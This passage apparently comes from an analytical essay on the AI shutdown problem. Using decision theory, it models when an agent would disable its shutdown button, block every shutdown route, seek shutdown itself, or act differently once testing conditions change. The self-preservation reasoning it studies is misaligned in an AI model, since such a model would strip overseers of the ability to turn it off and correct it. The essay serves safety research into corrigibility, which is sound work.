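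Designers who try to balance the value of shutdown against the value of continuing therefore have less room for error. Suppose Robot can make a press either certain or impossible, and that doing either lowers the value of every outcome by 1. The midpoint agent leaves the button alone if shutdown is worth between 7.14 and 11.54, while the cautious agent does so only between 8.33 and 11.11. Unlike ambiguity about the road, which only moved the safe range, ambiguity about the press narrows it at both ends. This is because the cautious agent uses the highest chance of a press when shutdown is worth less than continuing, and the lowest when shutdown is worth more.

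### Lessons from insurance

Economists have studied a similar question about people who face an accident of unknown probability. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, use a smoother rule than maxmin expected utility. Their agent weights each probability the accident might have and dislikes variation in its expected utility across those probabilities. They find that ambiguity aversion always raises the amount a person would pay to eliminate a risk, because eliminating the risk also eliminates the ambiguity about it. This result matches the row of the table in which Robot makes a press impossible.

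But ambiguity aversion can lower the amount a person would pay merely to make the accident less likely. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if the accident were more probable, and so expects to be poor more often. Money matters more to people when they are poor, so they are more reluctant to spend it beforehand. The effect is stronger if the precaution also makes the probability of an accident more ambiguous, as Robot's unreliable trick does. Alary and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Snow, in which ambiguity aversion leads to more precaution because the precaution cuts every possible probability by the same proportion, as halving the chance of a press does.

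In *Do You Trust Your Insurer?*, Peter and Ying similarly find that ambiguity aversion lowers the demand for insurance when people don't know how likely the insurer is to pay a claim. The policy might not pay out, just as cutting the cable might not stop the press.

Money is more useful to someone after a house fire than before it, but an agent that has been shut down has no use for its resources. Research on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death is therefore a closer parallel to shutdown than research on ordinary accidents. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2019), in *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*, start from a standard formula in which this amount depends on the difference between a person's utility when alive and when dead, divided by how much they expect to miss the money. Someone who is likely to die anyway has less reason to save, so they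 will pay more for a slightly better chance of survival. Treich had shown that, for this reason, an ambiguity-averse person will pay more when the risk of death is ambiguous than when it is known.

The same thing happens to Robot if its only sacrifice is doing worse at its job after midnight. Suppose it can lower the chance of a press by 0.05 in every ambiguous state, but the time this takes reduces the value of continuing from 10 to 10 − k. The cautious agent compares 0.45 × (10 − k) with 4, so it accepts any k up to 1.11. The midpoint agent compares 0.7 × (10 − k) with 6.5, so it accepts k only up to 0.71. When the action lowered the value of every outcome equally, both agents accepted a loss of up to 0.5. A cautious agent gives up more than a midpoint agent when the resource it gives up would be useless to it after a shutdown, as time and computing power often will be.

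Bleichrodt and colleagues also show that making an already ambiguous risk more ambiguous need not raise the price of survival further, and can lower it. For a maxmin agent, the effect depends on which end of the range moves. If Robot's range widens from 0.1–0.6 to 0–0.6, it still values leaving the button alone at 4 and would still give up at most 6 to make a press impossible. If the range instead widens to 0.1–0.7, it would give up as much as 7.

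### A small chance of being completely wrong

A range from 0.1 to 0.6 is very wide. In practice, an agent may have a good estimate of the chance of a press but some doubt about the whole model behind it. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, describe someone who is, say, 90% confident in one probability distribution and fears that otherwise she knows nothing at all. If μ is her best estimate and ε (epsilon) is the weight of her doubt, her set of priors contains every distribution of the form

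(1 − ε)μ + εq,

where q can be any distribution whatsoever. This is called a contaminated set of priors. The first part of the mixture is the same for every prior in the set, so only q affects which prior is least favourable, and the worst choice of q puts all its weight on the worst state. The value of an option f is therefore

V(f) = (1 − ε) × (expected utility of f under μ) + ε × (utility of f in its worst state).

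Nishimura and Ozaki derive this rule from conditions on preference. The main ones require, roughly, that the agent give weight ε to the worst result and the remaining weight to expected utility. If ε is 0, the rule is ordinary expected utility. *Worst-case expected utility* gives an intuitive reading of this kind of rule, in which the agent adds one unforeseen state to its model and assumes that each option would have its own worst result in that state.

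Suppose Robot's best estimate of the chance of a press is 1%, and ε is 0.1. Whether anyone presses the button is one of the things Robot might be wrong about. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility under the best estimate is 9.9 and its worst outcome is 0, so

V(Leave) = 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.91.

If Robot removes the button and nothing else can shut it down, it gets 10 in every state. It would give up as much as 1.09 units of utility to remove the button, as if the chance of a press were 10.9%. An expected-utility agent with the same best estimate would give up at most 0.1, so a 10% doubt about the model makes Robot willing to give up almost eleven times as much.

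Lowering Robot's best estimate of the chance of a press would barely reduce the amount it would give up to remove the button. If that estimate were one in a trillion, Robot would still give up about 1, while an expected-utility agent with the same estimate would give up almost nothing. This is a smaller version of pure maximin's jump at certainty. The jump is consistent with Gilboa and Schmeidler's continuity axiom, because the axiom concerns small changes in the known probabilities of a mixture, while removing the button changes which outcomes are possible in the ambiguous states.

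The same feature limits the fixation. Suppose Robot removes the button but somebody could still cut the power to the building. Its best estimate of the probability of shutdown falls to zero, but it cannot rule shutdown out. Removing the button is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and Robot would give up at most 0.09 to do it, slightly less than the expected-utility agent would. Robot would give up a lot to make shutdown impossible but gains very little from a measure that leaves it possible. This may be reassuring, since people usually have more than one way to turn off a machine, but it also gives Robot a strong reason to look for a plan that blocks all of them at once.

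Contaminated sets are common in robust reinforcement learning, which trains agents to do well even if their model of the environment is somewhat wrong. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an environment that can arbitrarily disturb the next state with a small probability R, and cites Nishimura and Ozaki among the earlier users of contaminated sets. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula, estimating the value of what comes next as R times the value of the worst state plus (1 − R) times the value of the state that actually followed.

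Here the disturbance can lead to any state after any action, so no amount of interference can make shutdown impossible. Even an agent that has just disabled its button must allow for a jump straight into shutdown. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that such an agent has the same best policy as an ordinary agent that discounts the future more steeply, with the discount factor γ (the weight on the next step's value relative to this one's) reduced to γ(1 − R). The term for the worst state is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect the choice.

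For example, if γ is 0.99 and R is 0.1, the reduced factor is 0.891, and a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as about 3.2 instead of 9.0. This kind of worst-case agent is therefore less patient than an ordinary one and, by the reasoning behind the Third Theorem, will usually give up less now to avoid a later shutdown. The paper presents its result as a sign that contaminated sets have limited uses, which is fair, since designers could get the same behaviour by lowering γ. The result also means that this kind of worst-case training does not in itself make an agent fixate on the button.

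### When something is worse than shutdown

So far shutdown has been the worst possible outcome. Now suppose there is also an outcome worth −100, which Robot's best estimate gives no probability but its contaminated set allows for.

The disaster might be a fire that destroys all the region's medicine, which could happen whether Robot is on or off. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.09, and removing the button is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Removing it therefore gains Robot 0.09. All the weight that Robot reserves for the worst case now goes to the fire rather than to shutdown.

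Alternatively, the disaster might be possible only while Robot is running. For instance, Robot might send out a mislabelled drug that poisons patients. The other two actions have the same values as in the fire case, but a certain shutdown now guarantees 0.

| Action | Nothing worse than shutdown | Fire possible with Robot on or off | Poisoning possible only with Robot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the button | 10 | −1 | −1 |
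| Leave the button alone | 8.91 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Shut down for certain | 0 | −10 | 0 |

When Robot thinks it might poison people, it turns itself off, and would give up as much as 1.09 to do so. An expected-utility agent with the same best estimate would value continuing at 10 and stay on. So the same rule, with the same doubt about the model, can make an agent try to stay on or turn itself off, depending on which outcome it ranks worst.

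Robot's choice depends on the size of the loss as well as the rank. If the poisoning were worth −80, removing the button would be worth 9 − 8 = 1, and Robot would want to keep running. With ε at 0.1, Robot prefers a certain shutdown to a future with no button only if the disaster is more than nine times as bad as continuing is good. With ε at 0.01, the disaster has to be more than 99 times as bad.

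Robot's preferences are also odd if the press itself is ambiguous. Suppose Robot cannot guarantee that its button will be pressed and can only raise its best estimate of the chance from 1% to 90%. The poisoning is still possible, so this action is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, which is far worse than leaving the button alone. Robot therefore prefers a 1% chance of a press to a 90% chance, even though it prefers a certain shutdown to continuing. Better Chances does not strictly apply, because it concerns definite probabilities, but the link it draws between preferring an outcome and wanting a higher chance of it no longer holds. If Robot had a definite probability for the press and only the poisoning were ambiguous, any increase in the chance of a press would be an improvement.

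This breakdown is no use to designers, because an agent in this position either shuts itself down or, if it cannot be sure of doing so, has a mild reason to remove its shutdown button.

The order in which Robot addresses possible bad outcomes also matters. Suppose fire is the worst case at first, and Robot would give up at most 0.09 to remove the button. Robot then installs sprinklers that make fire impossible. Shutdown is now the worst remaining outcome, and Robot would give up as much as 1.09 to remove the button, about twelve times the earlier amount, although nothing about the button has changed. Testing such an agent while some other outcome is its worst case could therefore give a misleading impression of how it will behave once that outcome is ruled out.

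### What decides where shutdown ranks

Whether shutdown ranks last depends on what the designers reward and what value they give to being off. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* how easily designers could settle this by accident. They study AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that can learn to earn reward in any computable environment, and a simpler version that already knows its environment.

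AIXI predicts what it will observe next, but its probabilities can add up to less than 1. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it gets no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to permanently entering a state where the reward is 0. Nobody has to program this zero in, because an agent that has stopped observing collects no reward.

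Whether the agent chooses to stay alive then depends on the sign of the other rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can earn 0.6 on each of three remaining steps. Staying alive is worth 1.8 and certain death is worth 0, so it stays alive. If each reward is lowered by 1, staying alive is worth 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards are never negative and the agent can earn something by staying alive, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it. They also prove that it takes such an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative.

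Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. Here it does, because the implicit reward for being dead stays at 0 while the others change. If the designers had included death as an explicit state and subtracted 1 there too, death would be worth −3 over the same three steps and the agent would stay alive. Likewise, the zero point of the utility function in maxmin expected utility is arbitrary only if changing it shifts the utility of shutdown along with that of every other outcome.

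These theorems concern agents that maximise expected reward, so the effect does not depend on worst-case reasoning. But where shutdown ranks among the outcomes matters even more under a worst-case rule. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than an immediate and permanent shutdown, so the rule gives shutdown the extra weight it puts on the worst case. More generally, an agent whose total score can only go up will always rank stopping now at or below everything that might follow. Robot, which counts delivered boxes and never loses any, is such an agent. It ranks shutdown last unless its designers also penalise it for doing harm.

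If rewards can be both positive and negative, caution can reverse the agent's preference about shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 0, Robot expects a reward of 0.05 on its next and final step, and the worst possible reward is −1. An expected-utility agent prefers to stay on. If Robot instead gives the worst case a weight of ε = 0.1, staying on is worth 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.055, so it prefers to be shut down. Designers can also choose the value of shutdown, for instance zero, but they still have to know how other outcomes compare with it.

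Martin and colleagues connect their results to the shutdown problem by tentatively suggesting an agent designed to seek its own death. It would destroy itself as soon as it could, before improving itself into something more dangerous. They admit that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant challenge. The usual reasons for banning shutdown-seeking behaviour also apply fully to this design.

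They also show that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe. Each time it survives a danger, it gives more weight to the hypothesis that there was no danger. Only its own death would be decisive evidence against this hypothesis, and it can't learn from its own death. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero. After working for a thousand nights without a press, Robot might likewise come to think that a press is very unlikely, although people can restart Robot, so it could learn from earlier presses.

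With this kind of learning, the amount an expected-utility agent would give up to control the button falls towards zero. With a contaminated set and a fixed ε of 0.1, it falls only to 1. Long experience of being left alone doesn't end the fixation, because the agent still allows that the experience may be misleading.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought this much concern for remote possibilities was reason enough to reject maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he wrote that maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people noticed how often they recommended unacceptable choices. He was arguing against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to derive principles of justice.

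In Harsanyi's example, you live in New York and are offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin you should stay, however safe the plane and however good the job, because the worst outcome of going is death and a dull job is the worst that can happen if you stay. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or get married. He thinks it is irrational to let your behaviour depend entirely on unlikely misfortunes "regardless of how little probability you are willing to assign to them".

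Harsanyi's example assumes, as he states in passing, that you have no chance of dying soon if you stay in New York. If you might also die under a New York bus, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin is indifferent between them. As with Robot and the fire, a remote possibility determines a worst-case agent's choice only if one of the agent's options would rule it out. Indifference between the two jobs is hardly sensible either, so this point changes the form of Harsanyi's objection without answering it.

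A better reply is that the objection applies to pure maximin but not to every rule that takes a minimum. Suppose death is worth 0, the dull job in New York 60 and the excellent job in Chicago 100, and your best estimate of the chance of a crash is one in a million. With a contaminated set and ε at 0.1, the Chicago job is worth about 90, so you take it. You would stay in New York only if ε were above about 0.4. If you might die in New York too, the dull job would be worth only 54 with ε at 0.1, and you would choose Chicago for any ε below 1.

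Harsanyi says the basic trouble with maximin is that it violates a continuity requirement. Gilboa and Schmeidler's continuity axiom also answers part of this complaint. When the chance of a crash is known, a maxmin expected-utility agent weights it exactly as an expected-utility agent would. It gives extra weight only to ambiguous possibilities, and the set of priors limits how much.

A contaminated set increases the loss Robot would accept to remove the button by at most ε times the difference in value between continuing and shutdown. If ε is 0.1 and the difference is 10, the increase is at most 1, whereas pure maximin would accept any loss smaller than 10. If continuing were worth 10,000, the increase could be as much as 1,000. There is no limit on how many times larger Robot's acceptable loss can be than an expected-utility agent's. When the best estimate of the probability of a press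 is one in a million, it is about 100,000 times as large. A contaminated set therefore distorts the agent's priorities most when a press is very unlikely, as it presumably will be in practice.

A set based on evidence about the particular event would do better. Suppose records from similar warehouses put the chance of a press between 0.5% and 2%, and Robot uses this range without reserving any further weight for the worst case. Robot would then give up at most 0.2 to make a press impossible, only twice what an expected-utility agent would give up at a best estimate of 1%. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow any closed, convex set of priors, including the set of all priors. With that set, a traveller unsure how safe the plane was would refuse to board it, as Harsanyi feared.

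## Hedging and planning ahead with a set of probabilities

Maxmin expected utility satisfies Better Chances when shutdown has a fixed value, as it does for a Robot that cares only about the boxes it delivers itself. Suppose instead that Robot wants the clinic to get its medicine and doesn't mind who brings it. If nobody presses the button, Robot drives over the hill and delivers 10 boxes if the road is open and none if it is flooded. If somebody presses it, a night crew sends a boat, which delivers 10 boxes if the road is flooded and none if it is open. The probability that the road is open is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the supervisor's decision is independent of the weather.

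| Chance of a press | Expected boxes, road open | Expected boxes, road flooded | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Robot values continuing and shutting down at 2 each, so Better Chances would require it to be indifferent between all probabilities of the button being pressed. But it strictly prefers a 50% chance to any other. At 50%, the clinic can expect five boxes whatever the weather, so the ambiguity no longer matters. The axiom of uncertainty aversion permits this preference for mixtures.

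Better Chances can also fail when Robot clearly prefers to stay on. Suppose Robot's van could carry 30 boxes over an open road, while the boat still carries 10. Continuing is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 and shutdown is worth 2. But a 75% chance of a press gives an expected 7.5 boxes in either weather, so Robot prefers a 75% chance of being shut down to no chance. An expected-utility agent that gave the road even odds would value continuing at 15 and shutdown at 5, and would choose Prevent.

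With the 10-box van and the usual press probabilities, Robot values Prevent at 2.6, Leave at 5 and Cause at 2.6, so it strictly prefers to leave the button alone. This doesn't avoid the First Theorem, since the preference depends on Leave happening to give the chance of a press that Robot wants. If a more relaxed supervisor lowered the chance under Leave to 10%, and Cause would raise it to 50%, Robot would choose Cause and give up to 2.4 to do so. With a stricter supervisor and a 90% chance under Leave, it would give up as much to bring the chance down to 50%.

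Robot's preferred chance also depends on its prospects. It rises from 50% to 75% when the van gets bigger, although the button and the supervisor haven't changed. An agent like this has a target for how often people should press its button, so it isn't neutral about the button, and people have no reason to share that target. Designers could remove the target by making Robot indifferent to what the night crew achieves, but shutdown would then have a fixed value and Better Chances would hold again.

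### Can a coin toss remove ambiguity?

If Robot can reliably press its own button or block it, it doesn't need a supervisor with the right habits. It could toss a fair coin, then press the button on heads and block it on tails. Whether the coin toss gives Robot the hedge it wants is a version of an old dispute about Ellsberg's urns.

Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that tossing a coin makes ambiguity aversion pointless. If you bet on red from the ambiguous urn when the coin lands heads and on black when it lands tails, your chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn holds. The urn with 50 balls of each colour gives you the same chance, so you have no reason to prefer it.

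Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems with this argument. First, Ellsberg's subjects could not choose their colour and urn freely, so they had nothing to randomise over. Second, someone who slightly prefers red may refuse to bet on black when the coin lands tails. Third, and most important here, Raiffa considers each colour of ball and asks how the coin affects your chances, but it is equally natural to consider each side of the coin and ask which bet you then hold. That bet is ambiguous either way, so on this view the toss achieves nothing.

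Saito thinks that both ways of looking at the coin are legitimate, and gives axioms for a rule that combines them. The agent puts a weight δ, between 0 and 1, on the view that its randomising removes the ambiguity. The value of a randomisation is

δ × (value of the options mixed state by state) + (1 − δ) × (average of the options' separate values).

Robot's coin toss is then worth δ × 5 + (1 − δ) × 2, or 2 + 3δ. Robot prefers to toss the coin whenever δ is above 0, but if δ is 0, the toss is worth no more than continuing or shutting down. Saito also reports Christoph Kuzmics's result that agents behave as if they were neutral towards ambiguity if they can randomise in their heads, can stick to the outcome, and believe that this removes the ambiguity. Robot's 50% fits this result, since an expected-utility agent that gave the road even odds would be indifferent between all chances of a press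 and might pick 50% too.

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, show that whether an agent gains from randomising can depend on which uncertainty resolves first. An agent with dynamically consistent preferences, meaning roughly that it doesn't later regret its plans, is indifferent to randomising before the ambiguity resolves, but may strictly prefer some randomisations that take place afterwards. In Robot's case, if the coin is tossed first, Robot will soon be holding either the hill road or the boat, each worth 2 to it. Since Robot knows it will value its position at 2 however the coin lands, it can hardly value it at 5 now without some conflict between its present and later preferences.

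Experimenters often ask a subject to make several choices and then pick one at random to count. If the subject bets on an event in one choice and against it in another, the random pick gives them an even chance of winning whether or not the event happens. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) tested whether subjects treat this as a hedge. Their results suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into a single problem, while the other half considered each choice separately.

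Neither half is necessarily making a mistake. For an artificial agent, though, a person or the training process has to set the order of calculation, and that order determines whether the agent has a target for its shutdown button.

### Two ways of working backwards

As Thornley words it, the Backward Induction condition does not settle the order. It requires the agent only to predict its later lotteries, not to put a value on each one before mixing them.

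For an expected-utility agent this makes no difference, since the average of the values equals the value of the average. For Robot, the two calculations come apart:

- **Mix first.** Robot predicts that it will drive over the hill if nobody presses the button and that the crew will send the boat if somebody does. It mixes the two prospects in each state of the road and then takes the minimum. A press probability of 0.5 is worth 5.
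- **Value first.** Robot takes the minimum for the hill road, which is 2, and the minimum for the boat, which is also 2. It then averages them. Every press probability is worth 2.

An agent that mixes the two prospects before valuing them satisfies Thornley's wording and keeps the hedge. If it values each prospect first, which is what economists usually mean by backward induction, it loses the hedge completely. The value of an action is then (1 − p)V(U) + pV(P), however ambiguous the prospects are. Better Chances therefore holds for the button, as it does when shutdown has a fixed value, and the First Theorem applies. An ambiguity-averse agent escapes the theorem only if it takes a single minimum over the whole night.

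### A plan that the agent abandons

An agent that mixes first also has trouble carrying out its plans. To see how, suppose it learns something and updates its set of priors in the usual way, by applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately. The results form its new set.

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) illustrates this with another of Ellsberg's urns. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or green. Suppose the agent thinks between 15 and 45 balls are blue. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3. A bet on "red or green" could win with probability as low as 1/2, if 45 balls are blue, so the agent prefers "blue or green".

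Now suppose somebody draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't green. If the urn held 15 blue balls, the probability that the ball is blue is 15/45, or 1/3. If it held 45, the probability is 45/75, or 3/5. The bet on "blue or green" can now win only on blue, so it is worth 1/3. The bet on "red or green" can win only on red, whose lowest probability is 2/5, so the agent now prefers it. If the ball had been green, the agent would have been indifferent between the bets. So whatever it learns, it will like the bet it originally rejected at least as much as the one it chose. This happens because the number of blue balls didn't affect the chance of winning "blue or green" while green could still win, but does once green is ruled out.

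The same thing can happen even if Robot learns nothing about the weather. Suppose that, if nobody presses the button, Robot can also use the railway, which delivers 3 boxes whether or not the road is open. Before midnight, with an even chance of a press, a plan to take the hill road is worth 5, while a plan to use the railway is worth only 2.5 because it gives up the hedge between the road and the boat. Midnight passes and nobody presses the button. This is no evidence about the road, so after updating, the probability that it is open still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The hill road on its own is worth 2 and the railway is worth 3, so Robot takes the railway.

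Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, studies agents who are inconsistent in this way, in that their preferences do not change when they learn the result of an independent randomisation. Bade allows this deliberately, because without some such inconsistency an agent's aversion to ambiguity might never show in its behaviour.

The general conflict is between dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which expected-utility agents can satisfy together. Dynamic consistency requires that if the agent would prefer one plan to another after every possible piece of news, it prefers that plan now. Consequentialism requires it to ignore what would have happened in situations that can no longer arise, such as the boat trip once midnight has passed. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* that accounting for ambiguity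 aversion generally means giving up one of the two.

The table gives the values of Prevent, Leave and Cause, in that order, for a Robot that adopts each of the three main responses, assuming the usual press probabilities.

| Response | Hill road only | Hill road or railway |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the set of priors until it is rectangular | 2, 2, 2 | 2.9, 2.5, 2.1 |
| Plan around later choices | 2.6, 5, 2.6 | 2.9, 2.5, 2.1 |
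| Stick to the initial plan | 2.6, 5, 2.6 | 2.9, 5, 2.6 |

### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider keep both properties by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with other members' probabilities for whatever comes after it. The later probabilities can come from a different member for each possible piece of news. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

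Robot's original set is not rectangular, because each of its priors gives the road the same probability of being open whether or not somebody presses the button. To make the set rectangular, we have to add a prior on which the road is open with probability 0.2 if nobody presses the button and 0.8 if somebody does. On this prior, Robot probably meets a flood if nobody presses the button, and the boat probably has no water if somebody does, so Robot's expected payoff is 2 whatever the chance of a press. The hedge disappears because Robot now allows that the supervisor's decision might be correlated with the weather in the worst possible way, although it knows that the two are unrelated.

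A rectangular agent satisfies Thornley's Backward Induction condition and the stronger requirement to value each later prospect first, so it also satisfies Better Chances. When the railway is available, Robot prefers continuing (worth 3) to shutdown (worth 2) and reliably chooses Prevent.

The enlarged set can also contradict what the agent knows. In the urn with 90 balls, exactly a third of the balls are red, but the smallest rectangular set containing the original one includes priors that put the probability of red as low as 1/5 and as high as 5/9. The bet on "blue or green" falls in value from 2/3 to 4/9, while "red or green" is still worth 1/2. The agent becomes consistent only by reversing the preference that made Ellsberg's example convincing. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases.

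They think it is much more natural when beliefs come one step at a time. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the agent has only a range for the probability of a rise, which past steps do not change. A Robot with a new supervisor every night, each as unpredictable as the last, would be in a similar position. Nothing would connect one night's least favourable probability to the next night's, so Robot could choose them separately without believing anything odd.

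Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. If Robot hears a reliable report on the hill road at eleven at night and the supervisor decides at midnight, Robot's original set is already rectangular. With only the hill road available, a 50% chance of a press will be worth 5 to Robot after either report, so it is worth 5 beforehand. If the road report came at eleven instead of one in the morning, Robot would therefore go from being indifferent to its button to wanting a 50% chance of a press.

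An agent cannot avoid this dependence by being consistent for every possible order of news. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* uses a strong form of dynamic consistency, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* points out that this required limiting the events on which the agent updates, because otherwise the rule would have reduced to expected utility. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find a similar condition for a smoother rule than maxmin expected utility. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that if an agent values later prospects first and meets a standard monotonicity condition, its aversion to ambiguity must stay the same when every outcome improves by the same amount, as it already does under maxmin expected utility.

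### Planning around later choices

An agent can instead keep its original priors and accept that it will sometimes want to abandon its plans. Under consistent planning, which the economist Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s, it predicts what it will later choose and picks the best plan among those it would carry out. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, derives this policy for ambiguity-averse agents from assumptions about their preferences over whole decision trees. The most important assumption, sophistication, concerns how an agent resolves conflicts between its preferences at different points in the tree.

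Consistent planning is very close to Thornley's Backward Induction condition, so that condition holds. Robot predicts that it will take the railway if nobody presses the button, so it no longer counts on the hill road to offset the boat. Delivery by railway is the same in either weather, and Robot values an action at 3 − p, where p is the chance of a press. It therefore chooses Prevent, which makes p lowest.

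Without the railway, the same Robot would have left the button alone. It mixes the predicted prospects before taking the minimum, so it gets the full benefit of the hedge when no later choice would spoil it. Consistent planning therefore satisfies Backward Induction but not, in general, Better Chances. Whether such an agent interferes with its button can depend on an option it would be better off without. Before midnight, Robot would give up as much as 2.1 to lock itself out of the railway, because it could then choose Leave and get 5 instead of choosing Prevent and getting 2.9.

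### Sticking to the initial plan

Robot could also take the hill road simply because that was the plan. If it has locked the railway gate, this fits easily into Thornley's framework, since Backward Induction covers lotteries that an agent gets without choosing. If the gate is open, Robot's later preferences must still support the plan.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) provides them by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. For example, if nobody presses the button, Robot might keep only the priors that give the road at least an even chance of being open. The hill road is then worth 5 and the railway 3, so Robot goes ahead as planned. This preserves dynamic consistency and Ellsberg's original pattern of choices but gives up consequentialism, because the boat trip, which can no longer happen, still determines which priors Robot keeps. Knox,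 who finds consequentialism unattractive for ambiguity-averse agents, also gives it up and allows a wider class of sets of priors that he calls prismatic.

Backward Induction, as Thornley words it, holds here too, because Robot predicts that it will take the hill road and then does. But the stronger version fails, because the hill road is worth only 2 when Robot values it separately with all its priors. Thorstad notes that some authors reject backward induction as a principle for choices over time, although he doesn't challenge it himself. Thornley complains that an agent violating his condition would not think even one step ahead. That complaint doesn't apply to an agent that violates only the stronger version, such as the committed Robot, which thinks ahead and then does what it decided to do.

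Updating of this kind can instead conflict with other conditions of the First Theorem. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, explain that it must depend on which options were available at the start, on which plan was best then, or on both. If it depends on the available options, it conflicts with Option Set Independence. Robot's case also conflicts with Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because Robot's ranking of the same two trips after the same news depends on what it did to the button. Once midnight has passed, Robot must prefer the hill road to the railway if it chose Leave, but the railway if it chose Prevent. After Prevent, its best plan was the railway, at 2.9 against 2.6.

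These violations let the committed Robot keep its hedge, so it still has a target for how often people press its button. With the railway available, it still chooses Leave when Leave gives a 50% chance of a press. But if Leave gave only a 10% chance and Cause gave a 50% chance, it would choose Cause and give up as much as 2.1 to do so.

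## When a shutdown request carries information

In the warehouse examples, Robot could not learn from the supervisor's decision whether its plan was good. But people usually turn a machine off because they have noticed something wrong, and an agent that knows this can learn from their decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of such an agent.

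The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling an off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

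*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the game with an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob is an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees to the booking, which is then worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

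Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this for a perfectly rational human, meaning one who allows the plan exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her. Waiting is then never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident of one or the other. If the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

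### Why the First Theorem does not apply

The First Theorem covers only shutdown-influencing states, in which the agent's action changes the chance that the switch is pressed but nothing about what follows. The off-switch game breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that Rob should disable its switch, even though Rob would rather book the hotel than be switched off and could guarantee the booking at no loss. If Rob leaves the switch alone and Alice doesn't use it, the booking is worth 30 on average, because she would have stopped a bad one. If Rob disables the switch, the booking is worth only 10. The proof treats U(Leave) and U(Prevent) as equally good, but in this game U(Leave) is better.

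The advantage of waiting disappears if Alice's decision doesn't depend on the hotel. Suppose she switches Rob off 40% of the time at random. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob does better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by replacing the human with a chance event, such as lightning. Waiting is then worth a weighted average of the plan's expected value and 0, which can't be more than the larger of the two.

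### The same game with a set of priors

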